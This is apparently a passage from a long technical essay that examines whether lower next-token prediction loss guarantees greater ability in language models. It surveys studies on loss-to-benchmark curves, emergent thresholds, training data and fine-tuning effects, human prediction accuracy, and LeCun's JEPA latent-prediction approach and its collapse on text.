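- If κ is 2, the first 0.1 nats reduce the test loss by 0.19, and the last 0.1 nats reduce it by only 0.01.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues often found exponents below 1 for benchmark questions. They suggest that such questions resemble rare parts of the training text, which a model learns late. If models learn rare skills late, small reductions in loss near its floor could bring large gains in ability. This helps the sufficiency argument answer the detective novel problem, which is that solving the murder hardly changes the average loss.

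For models trained on ordinary English web text and tested on computer code, the exponent was above 1, so each further improvement in predicting the web text brought a smaller improvement on code. The floor E_test was also well above the loss that a model trained on code can reach. A model can therefore predict one kind of text perfectly and still predict another poorly.

### The training text sets the curve

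Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated what determines these curves. They collected over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and varied one factor at a time. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or architecture had little effect, and changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings (which control how training adjusts the parameters) had almost none.

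The following results are for networks with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, and Mamba is the predecessor of the Mamba-2 network used in the Othello tests. FineWeb-Edu contains web pages selected for their educational value, and C4 is a broader collection of web pages.

| Network | Training text | Average loss on five collections of general text | Average loss on five benchmarks |
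|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

All four networks predict general text about equally well, but those trained on educational pages have a much lower loss on the benchmarks. Most of the difference comes from MMLU, whose questions resemble school and university exams. The networks trained on C4 do slightly better on two tests of everyday common sense. A loss figure is therefore incomplete without the text it was measured on. Two developers who both train on human writing may get models with the same average loss but different abilities.

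The small effect of architecture is more encouraging for the argument. If very different networks end up on the same curve, what they learn probably depends more on the text than on their design, as one would expect from link 3. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether the networks also represent the text in similar ways. They note two possible exceptions to the small effect of architecture. Some published models that use the same vectors for input and output tokens were off the curve, and other researchers have found that adding layers gradually during training changes how loss translates into accuracy.

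Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models on a limited collection of text, then extended the training with either the same documents again or paraphrases of them by a small language model. Benchmark results followed the same curve against loss in both groups. Qin and colleagues conclude that loss predicts ability whatever the training setup. But their largest model had 600 million parameters, and models of that size score close to chance on hard benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the team measured how well the models predicted the reference answers instead of whether they could produce them.

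Lourie and colleagues call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits.) They say that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities as long as the pretraining data stay fixed, even if nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. They tested two transformer designs of up to 134 million parameters on a few easy benchmarks, and both followed the same trend. They add that changing the data breaks the correspondence. A developer can therefore use loss to choose between architectures, but not between datasets.

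### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

On eight of the 12 benchmarks that Du and colleagues used, including reading comprehension and trivia, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, all three model sizes stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The 2.2 figure is specific to the text and tokenizer they used, so it isn't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.97.

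Researchers had already been arguing about such jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and pointed out that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) replied that the jumps may come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. As the model steadily gets better at each token, its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A model that gets each token right 50 per cent of the time gives a correct answer 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent of the time at 80 per cent per token and 60 per cent of the time at 95 per cent per token.

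Du and colleagues tested this explanation by scoring the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities, began to improve earlier. But that needn't reflect knowledge, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options gets a better Brier score than one that puts all its probability on a random option. A toy experiment in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) gives the threshold some support. Small networks of different sizes acquired new recall abilities at nearly the same loss, though the smallest network was an exception for one ability.

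*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) offers another explanation. As models grow, they first get worse at hard questions and then better, while on easy questions they improve, dip and improve again. At first the two trends cancel out, so the average score stays flat. On this account, the change is real but more gradual than it looks.

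In the loss-to-loss studies, the loss on the right answers falls smoothly, but accuracy can still have a threshold. For example, a Mamba network followed the fitted curve on a science exam although its accuracy never rose above chance. A model can learn what answers to science questions usually sound like, which makes both the right and wrong answers more probable. Its loss on the right answer then falls long before it can pick that answer out.

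The thresholds support link 5 because they suggest that a lower loss can bring abilities no earlier model had. They also mean that a curve fitted to today's benchmarks can't predict results on tasks where every model still scores at chance.

### Base models and finished systems

Huang and colleagues tested only base models, citing the common belief that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and that later training changes it little. Sutskever held the same view in 2023. If this view were true, the correlation would also hold for finished systems. Huang and colleagues cite one study that found such a link for mathematical reasoning, but only in LLaMA models.

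The code study gives the belief some indirect support. After brief training in the answer format, weak models scored higher, some strong ones scored lower, and both groups moved closer to the curve. Light post-training can therefore make existing abilities easier to measure. But the leading systems of 2026 have had far more reinforcement learning than this, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that compression doesn't capture what models learn in post-training. A better test would be to give base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and check whether the best compressor still scored highest.

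## Why equal loss can come with unequal ability

Huang and colleagues found that, across most base models, lower loss goes with higher benchmark scores. This correlation doesn't provide the guarantee that the sufficiency argument requires, because two models can have the same loss but different abilities. Mayilvahanan and colleagues traced one such difference to the choice of training text, but models trained on the same text can also differ in ability at equal loss.

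### A few decisive tokens

Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains one token that only a reader who has followed the argument can predict, such as the result of a calculation. If a model raises its probability for that token from 0.01 to 0.9, it saves log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits, which averages to 0.0065 bits per token over the text. The model could save just as much on formatting by raising the probability of each of 100 commas and line breaks from 0.90 to just over 0.94. The average loss doesn't show which improvement took place.

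Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, drew the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he argued that a network learns spelling, grammar and common phrases early because they help it predict almost every word. After that, it can lower its loss only by removing errors such as treating a dead character as alive or predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer. On this view, reasoning comes from the last small reductions in loss.

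Whether Branwen is right depends on how much of the remaining excess loss falls on decisive tokens. Chinchilla's excess was about 0.23 bits per token. If one token in a thousand is decisive and each adds 6.5 bits of excess loss, these tokens account for less than 3 per cent of the excess. A model could then remove the other 97 per cent and still get every decisive token wrong. If ten tokens in a thousand are decisive, their share is 28 per cent, and large further reductions in loss soon require better predictions of some of them. Branwen's argument therefore holds for a model that reaches the floor. For a model at some distance from it, the argument also needs evidence that the latest gains came from reasoning and not from, say, better guesses at rare surnames.

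The newsletter Interconnects explains why very small gains could matter. If each step of a 1,000-step process succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole process finishes without an error 36.8 per cent of the time. Raising the success rate of each step to 99.99 per cent raises that figure to 90.5 per cent. If each step is one token, this improvement saves about 0.0013 bits per token, a fifth of what the decisive token saved. The calculation assumes that a single mistake ruins the result, which is too pessimistic for a model that can check its work. It also assumes that the saving falls on the steps of the process rather than elsewhere in the text.

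One way to test both views is to weight tokens differently. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) collected the losses of more than 50 open models on 550 short texts, most of them taken from benchmarks. They trained a small scoring layer, attached to a language model, to weight each token so that the weighted loss would predict the models' scores on a benchmark. They fitted the weights mainly on smaller models and tested the predictions on larger ones. On MMLU, the typical error was about 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for a curve based on the ordinary average loss. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 8 points, compared with 27. The ordinary average did slightly better only on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

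In a passage about people swapping coloured balls, the heavily weighted tokens were those a reader can predict only by working out who holds which ball. This supports the hypothesis in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that averaging the individual losses hides information they contain about ability. It also partly supports Branwen, since a model's losses on reasoning tokens do track its ability to reason. But Ge and colleagues had to learn the weights from models that already had benchmark scores, so the method can't identify the tokens Branwen's argument is about, which are those that matter for an ability no model has yet.

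### Different networks behind the same predictions

Two networks can predict identical token probabilities and still differ in how useful they are for other tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with artificial languages, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained transformers to fill in hidden tokens in sentences from a randomly generated grammar. Then they trained linear probes to identify parts of each sentence's grammatical structure from the networks' activations.

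One experiment compared an ordinary transformer with two alternatives. The first was a transformer trained with an extra objective, designed to worsen its performance on other tasks without raising its loss. The second was a lookup table that contained the exact probability of every token.

| Predictor | Loss | Task A (% correct) | Task B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
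| Sabotaged transformer | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lookup table had the lowest loss but did worst on the other tasks. The transformers had to compute their probabilities, and the intermediate results were useful for those tasks.

Liu and colleagues also found that networks kept improving on these tasks after their loss had stopped falling, and that larger networks beat smaller ones with almost the same loss. They connected all three findings to flatness. A network is in a flat region if small changes to its parameters hardly affect its loss. The flatter networks did better on the tasks. They also proved, under some technical assumptions, that the random noise in ordinary training pushes a network that has reached the lowest loss towards flatter regions. This proof is the best reply to their experiment, which showed that equal loss doesn't guarantee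 equal ability. They had to sabotage the training to produce the worse transformer, and ordinary training tends to find the better kind.

The 2022 experiment used small artificial languages. More recent work finds similar gaps in models trained on real text, at least after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, six of which required written reasoning.

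One of these models had a billion parameters and was trained on 140 tokens per parameter, seven times Chinchilla's ratio. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, its loss was 2.609. Versions trained with weight decay of 0.3 and 1.0 had higher losses, 2.621 and 2.706, but did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The increase from 2.609 to 2.706, about 0.1, is larger than the reduction that the corrected scaling law predicts for Chinchilla from a hundredfold increase in computation.

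Han and colleagues still found that lower loss usually went with better results. For their largest model, the weight decay that gave the lowest loss also gave the best results after fine-tuning. They accept that for very large models, or models trained on far more data, the benefit of a much lower loss may outweigh the reduced adaptability.

Longer training can also lower the loss while making a model harder to adapt. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in training. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion training tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy from 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent lower on several standard benchmarks than the copy from 2.3 trillion, and about the same as the copy from 1.5 trillion.

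In experiments to find the cause, adding the same amount of random noise to the parameters of much smaller models did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it too destroys more of what a long-trained model has learned. At first the benefit of further pretraining outweighs this damage, but eventually the damage grows faster. Gentler fine-tuning does less harm but also limits how much the model can learn from it.

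Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The ratio of data to parameters may explain this. The decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter in the smaller model, and the larger one was trained on only about 430. If the ratio is the cause, developers can avoid the decline by building larger models, and link 5 of the argument already assumes that both size and data grow.

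In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models on molecules written as strings of symbols and tested them on 36 properties, such as activity against HIV. One experiment used an even more extreme ratio of tokens to parameters, training a model with under 5 million parameters on four passes through 42 billion tokens. Its loss fell throughout training, but its usefulness for predicting properties peaked during the first pass. With linear probes, results on 26 of the 36 tasks got worse as the loss fell. Flatness didn't predict the results either. However, larger models did tend to do better, and a molecule's formula contains much less information about its effects in the body than a page of text does about its subject.

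Defenders can point to cases where the same kind of change improves both loss and benchmark scores. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with repeated passes over only 200 million tokens of web text. Loss was lowest when weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. Combining several such models lowered the loss further, and the best combination beat the best conventionally trained model by an average of 9 per cent on three benchmarks. They had chosen these methods only for their effect on loss.

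These results may not conflict with the perplexity-capability correspondence that Lourie and colleagues rely on. The evidence for that correspondence comes mostly from base models, while Han's and Springer's experiments measured models after fine-tuning. Loss can be a good guide to a base model's current performance but a worse guide to its performance after further training. But link 4 requires a model's knowledge to be usable on new tasks, and developers usually make it usable by training the model further.

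### Tasks that do not improve smoothly

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (the 39 per cent mentioned in the first section) improved reliably with scale. On those 18, performance rose smoothly along a line that a researcher could have extrapolated. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or did not change.

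Some of these irregularities are worse for the sufficiency argument than others. A sudden jump makes an ability hard to predict, but the ability still appears. A noisy result may mean only that the test has too few questions. The serious cases are tasks on which models get worse or don't improve as their loss falls, though a trend among small models may reverse in larger ones.

Some of the irregularity also comes from how researchers run the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which formatted the questions differently, for example by using a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in loss. The trend appeared in the other study, whose models covered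 a wider range of losses.

The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues tested models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models reached good scores at the higher loss. Two models trained on different data can therefore have equal loss on one text and different losses on another.

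*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits a curve to benchmark accuracy, which suggests that downstream results can be predictable, at least when the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. Lourie and colleagues concede that loss tracks performance to a surprising degree, and they expect better methods to remove some of the irregularity. Their result is a good reason not to assume that a given task will improve as predicted, but it is weaker evidence that models will never be able to do a given task.

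### People are poor at predicting tokens

General competence does not seem to require low loss, since people are worse than small language models at predicting the next token. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, measured human accuracy with a web game. Sixty participants read random web pages one token at a time, guessed the next token, and then saw the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses, of which 29 per cent were correct. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, got 56 per cent on the same material. GPT-Neo-125M, more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every participant. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and did no better than the rest.

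Language models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to guess the likeliest one, so the team also estimated people's loss. Since nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, participants saw the true next token beside one that a small model had suggested, and said how likely each was to be the real one. From many such comparisons, the researchers estimated the probability people gave to the true token. People again did worse than small models. The method has large errors, but with few comparisons it tends to make any predictor look better than it is.

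Part of the gap between models and people comes from the test's format. People aren't used to guessing fragments of words, and the gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. Models also remember far more names and facts, which *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests may explain some of their lead. The paper adds that a model can predict the next token better than people do and still be poor at planning.

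The result is consistent with the sufficiency argument, which claims that a low enough loss is sufficient for general ability, not that it is necessary. People have general ability without low loss. The small models are more awkward for the argument because they predict web text better than people do without coming close to human general competence. The threshold in link 3 must therefore be well below human loss, and human performance does not indicate how far below.

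Models with equal loss can differ in ability largely because loss is averaged over all tokens. A small model can gain a little on thousands of tokens by matching exactly how often each phrase occurs, and this can outweigh its failures on the few tokens that need thought. A person predicts those few tokens better but can still have a higher average loss, because they estimate phrase frequencies less accurately. If researchers compared the two only on the last line of a proof or the solution to a detective story, the person might well score better.

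### Traces of next-token training

A system trained to predict common text may also make characteristic mistakes on uncommon text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Tom McCoy and colleagues, reports tests for such mistakes. One used a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. The model seemed to favour words that usually occur together.

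An ideal predictor wouldn't make this mistake. Given the cipher and a correct worked example, it would assign almost all its probability to the true message, however odd the wording. Defenders can therefore attribute the error to loss that is still too high. But odd messages are rare, so errors on them add little to the average loss and training does little to correct them. Reasoning in writing before answering helps more. In a follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that o1, a 2024 model trained to reason this way, did far better, although it too was less accurate when the answer was unlikely.

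The systems of late 2026 still fail on some easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, point out that models capable of formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis still make such mistakes. They wrote 544 simple questions in groups of four, with each group testing the same skill in slightly different ways. They asked each of 18 models every question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 right answers.

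| Model | Correct on a single try (%) | All 16 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |

(Refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score in the second column by about four points.) A missing skill doesn't explain most of these failures. When one of the twelve best models made mistakes on a group, it usually had trouble with only one of the four questions and got the other three right every time. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely failed the other three.

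Only a small part of this looks like an effect of text prediction. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked the changed detail, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. This resembles the cipher result. But 73 per cent of the wrong answers were mistakes about pictures, such as miscounting objects, which are weak evidence about the effects of training on text. The developers had also post-trained all these systems, so the test can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

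Extra reasoning again removed much of the weakness on text. With high instead of low reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 correct answers rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on the mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on the vision questions.

People would fail such a strict test fairly often too. Human volunteers answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, below the top models' single-try scores. Someone with that accuracy whose errors were independent would get all four questions in a group right only 68 per cent of the time, even with one try at each. The selection also favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues had chosen questions that people mostly solved and that at least one earlier model had failed. More interestingly, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and were good at counting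 objects, where the models were weak.

Sutskever's remark in 2025 that models generalize dramatically worse than people was partly about such uneven performance. He described to Patel a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. He said that another student, who practises for 100 hours and does almost as well, is likely to have the better career. He also said that teenagers have seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and know much less, but they know it more deeply and don't make the mistakes that models make.

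He attributed much of the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness to reinforcement learning. He suspected that developers draw on the benchmarks they want to do well on when they choose training tasks. If so, that part of the gap comes from post-training and not from a limit of prediction. He was less sure about pretraining. When a model makes a mistake, he said, it is hard to tell whether it generalized badly or its training data contained too little on the subject. Benchmarks alone can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need to know what was in the training data, and then test the model on problems that require only information in that data.

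## Predicting tokens versus predicting latent representations

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of AMI Labs, traces the weaknesses of language models to what developers train them to predict. He told a Paris conference in July 2026 that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He wants networks to learn about the physical world by watching it, and to predict latent representations instead of the data themselves. A latent representation, or latent, is the vector a network uses internally to encode an input.

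AMI Labs discloses little about its progress, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Most of the public evidence comes from research papers, some by LeCun and his colleagues and some by outsiders.

### Irrelevant detail and compounding errors

LeCun argues that a network that has to predict every detail uses capacity on details that are unpredictable or irrelevant. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, gives the example of a field of grass in a video. A network that predicts pixels is penalized for every blade it gets wrong, even though nobody can predict each blade's exact position and few tasks depend on it.

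This objection is weaker for text prediction. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so when two words are equally likely, it can give each a probability of one half and has nothing more to learn about that choice. No model can list every possible next frame of a video in the same way. Writers also leave out most irrelevant detail, such as the individual blades of grass in a scene. That may be why Finzi and colleagues found far more learnable structure per token in text than in pictures or video.

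That finding is also relevant to LeCun's remark in Paris that a four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT, because more data doesn't necessarily contain more to learn. But Finzi and colleagues measured what networks learn when they predict pixels or tokens, and LeCun argues that networks might learn more from the same video with a different objective. Some of his objection also applies to text. A language model lowers its loss by learning how often an author prefers "big" to "large", which takes up capacity it could use for something else.

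Since 2023 LeCun has also argued that errors compound when a model writes one token at a time. As with the 1,000-step process in the previous section, a small risk of error at each token would ruin most long answers. But many tokens are easy, and a model that reasons in writing can notice a mistake and go back. The leading systems of 2026 have written long proofs, token by token, that proof checkers accept. These results are partly due to reinforcement learning and the checkers, but they show that errors don't have to accumulate as fast as this calculation suggests.

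In *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) list error accumulation as one of the main weaknesses of language models. They also cite evidence that models represent information about tokens beyond the next one. In GPT-J-6B, an open language model, researchers could predict the next two or three tokens from the activations of the middle layers.

Wyatt and colleagues describe a different problem, taken from Bachmann and Nagarajan, which arises because a model in training always sees the correct text so far. If the model has to write out a route through a maze, every step after the correct first turn may just follow the corridor, so it gets a lot of practice at following corridors and little at choosing the turn. On path-finding tasks of this kind, models reached 100 per cent accuracy in training but failed completely when they had to write the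 route themselves. They failed because they had never learned to choose the first turn, and a lower error rate on the easy steps would not have helped.

### How a JEPA learns

In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The version for images works like this:

1. Cut an image into patches and hide some of them.
2. A network, the context encoder, turns the visible patches into latents.
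3. A second network, the target encoder, encodes the complete image. Its latents for the hidden patches are the targets.
4. A third network, the predictor, takes the context encoder's latents and the position of a hidden patch, and guesses the latent of that patch.
5. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce the squared distance between the guess and the target.
6. The target encoder's parameters then move slightly towards those of the context encoder.

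In the notation of Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, slightly simplified, the loss on hidden patch j is

$$\left\| g\big(f(x_C),\,p_j\big) - \bar f(x)^{(j)} \right\|^2$$

where x is the image, x_C is its visible part, p_j is the position of the patch, f is the context encoder, f̄ is the target encoder and g is the predictor.

Since the targets are latents, the encoders can leave out the grass, but they could also leave out everything else. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would make prediction trivial and bring the loss to zero. Researchers call this collapse. In a milder form, the latents vary but only in a few directions.

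The separate target encoder helps prevent collapse. Training doesn't adjust it directly to reduce the loss, so it can't directly change the targets to match the predictions. This works well in practice, although the loss itself doesn't rule out collapse. Other methods discourage collapse explicitly. VICReg and Barlow Twins penalize latents whose components barely vary or duplicate one another, and LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Contrastive methods push the latents of unrelated inputs apart.

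### Why latent loss is not a code length

Arithmetic coding turns a model's token loss into the size of a compressed file, but no such conversion exists for the loss of a JEPA. Halving every predicted and target latent would cut the squared error to a quarter, even though the network had learned nothing. A hidden patch also can't be rebuilt from a latent that leaves out its details, however accurately the network predicts that latent.

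Hong (2026) proves in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that a perfect latent loss guarantees nothing about token loss. Suppose a text alternates between "yes" and "no". A good token predictor has zero loss after the first word. If an encoder gives every text the same latent, its latent loss is also zero. But a token prediction based on that latent can use only the overall frequencies of the two words, so its loss is 1 bit per word.

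Links 1 and 2 of the sufficiency argument therefore don't apply to JEPAs. Every pattern a token predictor misses adds bits to its loss, but a JEPA's encoder can ignore a pattern without increasing the loss. LeCun considers this freedom the method's advantage. But it means that something other than the loss has to determine what the network keeps, such as the developer's choice of which parts to hide or the method used to prevent collapse. Researchers can judge a JEPA only by testing its latents on other tasks.

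### When ignoring detail helps

In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out when predicting latents is better than reconstructing the data. They compared two kinds of linear model, which are simple enough to solve exactly. One reconstructs the original data from an altered copy. The other makes the latents of two altered copies match, with a constraint that prevents collapse.

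The data contain a useful signal and irrelevant noise. The alterations add more noise of the same kind, α times as strong, so that the model can learn to ignore it. With labelled data, a large enough dataset makes up for badly chosen alterations. Without labels it does not, and α has to exceed a threshold even with unlimited data. In the simplest case, the signal has one component with variance s, the noise has variance v, and the other alterations add variance t to the signal alone. The general result then reduces to:

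- latent prediction: α² > t/s
- reconstruction: α² > v(s + t)/s² − 1

When s = 4 and t = 1, latent prediction requires α² above 0.25, however strong the noise is. With weak noise (v = 1), reconstruction has a negative threshold, so it succeeds even if the alterations add no noise, but with strong noise (v = 40) it requires α² above 11.5. A model that reconstructs its input keeps whatever varies most, which is the signal when v = 1 and the noise when v = 40. The two methods have the same threshold when the noise is as strong as the signal.

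Deep networks behaved as the theory predicts. Van Assel and colleagues damaged photographs with pixelation, blur or noise, and trained a linear classifier on each network's latents. From the mildest to the most severe damage, accuracy fell by an average of 25 per cent for MAE, which reconstructs hidden pixels, and 10.5 per cent for DINO, which matches latents. The theory covers squared errors on numerical data, so it leaves open which objective suits text, where models predict probabilities over tokens.

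### Video and robots

The best evidence for JEPAs comes from video. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2, whose encoder has up to a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then fixed the encoder and trained small classifiers on its latents. The model scored 77.3 per cent on Something-Something v2, a test of recognizing motions. On Epic-Kitchens-100, a test of predicting what a person in a kitchen will do next, it scored 39.7 per cent with five guesses allowed, a relative improvement of 44 per cent over the previous best. Scale helps latent prediction too. More video, a larger encoder, longer training and higher resolution together raised average accuracy on six tasks by 4 points, to 88.2 per cent.

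For robots, the team trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot arm video. It predicts the next frame's latent from the current latent and an action. To plan, the system takes a picture of the goal and searches for actions that should bring the current latent close to the picture's latent. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and place objects, although the training data contained no video from those laboratories and no rewards. The researchers had to supply the goal pictures, including those for intermediate steps.

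This partly meets the requirement of link 4, because the encoder learned from passive video and then helped with a new kind of task. But action data also contributed, and V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about videos only after the team connected it to a language model trained to predict tokens.

Kim groups V-JEPA 2 with two successors from 2026, V-JEPA 2.1 and LeWorldModel, and warns against treating good video prediction as evidence of good planning. Researchers have to test planning separately, by letting the model control something and respond to the results. Tech Times reported in June 2026 that new preprints from LeCun's circle supported the JEPA objective in theory but found current models brittle.

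### Why the text version collapsed

JEPAs have had much less success with text. Suppose a sentence reads "The share price went ___ today", and "up" and "down" are equally likely. If the latents of the two words are +1 and −1, the guess with the lowest average squared error is 0, which represents neither word, and the loss is 1. Only a change to the encoder, not a better predictor, can lower the loss, by giving both words the same latent and so discarding the most important word in the sentence. A token predictor would give each word a probability of one half and keep them distinct.

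In general, as Dinh and Vo show, the expected loss is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat z - z\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat z - \mathbb{E}[z\mid \text{context}]\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(z\mid \text{context})$$

Here z is the target and ẑ is the guess. A better predictor reduces the first part, but the second depends only on the encoders. The second part stays small for most images, because a hidden patch surrounded by sky is almost certainly sky. For text it stays large unless the encoder maps the alternatives to the same representation.

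To test this, Dinh and Vo trained an image version on 100,000 photographs and a text version on 100,000 sentences from the web, using the same training schedule. In the text version, they hid one to five stretches of up to five tokens. The image version trained smoothly. In the text version, the context carried little information about the targets from early on. At step 9,340, when the leftover variance was about twice that of the image version, the loss on new sentences rose sharply. The effective number of directions of the latents on new text later fell from about 4.7 to 1.6. Five repetitions with different sentences followed the same pattern.

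They also trained several text encoders on 3 million sentences and tested classifiers on the latents. BERT, which predicts probabilities for hidden tokens, classified film reviews as positive or negative with 82 per cent accuracy, while the JEPA scored 50 per cent, the same as chance. BYOL, which matches the latents of two altered copies of a sentence, also scored 50 per cent when they hid words, but 62 per cent when they replaced words instead. This fits their explanation, since a replacement leaves less for the network to infer.

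The experiments were small, and even the image version used fewer than five effective directions out of 1,280. The result also covers only one way of predicting latents from text. An earlier method, data2vec, predicts latents for hidden parts of text, speech and images, and got competitive results on all three. Dinh and Vo conclude only that a method for text has to represent several plausible continuations separately.

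### Keeping the token loss

One way to do that is to add latent prediction to token prediction instead of replacing it. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, used data in which each example comes in two forms, such as an English description of a text pattern and the same pattern in code. Their loss is

$$\text{token loss} + \lambda \, d\big(\mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(\text{description})),\ \mathrm{Enc}(\text{code})\big)$$

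where d measures the angle between two latents and λ sets the weight of the second term. The language model itself serves as both encoder and predictor. The extra term makes training slower but adds no cost when the finished model is in use.

They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write the code from the description. Accuracy was 52 per cent with the token loss alone and 71 per cent with both terms. When they trained a network from scratch on the same data, adding the second term raised accuracy from 54 to 61 per cent. The method also helped with three other model families, and with mathematics problems and database queries.

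In the main experiment, token loss was almost the same with and without the latent term, so differences in token loss could not explain the 19-point gap. This looks like another case where models with equal loss differ in ability. But the comparison used the loss during fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues note that their method overfits less, so the losses on new examples may have differed. They also found that training on token loss alone did not reduce the latent loss. A good token predictor therefore doesn't automatically produce matching latents for two forms of the same content.

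Dinh and Vo point out that LLM-JEPA's accuracy falls to zero without the token loss. One would expect this however good the latents are, because nothing else trains the model to write the code.

Matching latents don't guarantee a right answer either. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) repeated the code-writing test and found that LLM-JEPA still made mistakes on examples where the two latents pointed in almost the same direction. Its accuracy averaged 69 per cent. Storing earlier training examples and showing them to the model again raised accuracy to 84 per cent with the same amount of computation.

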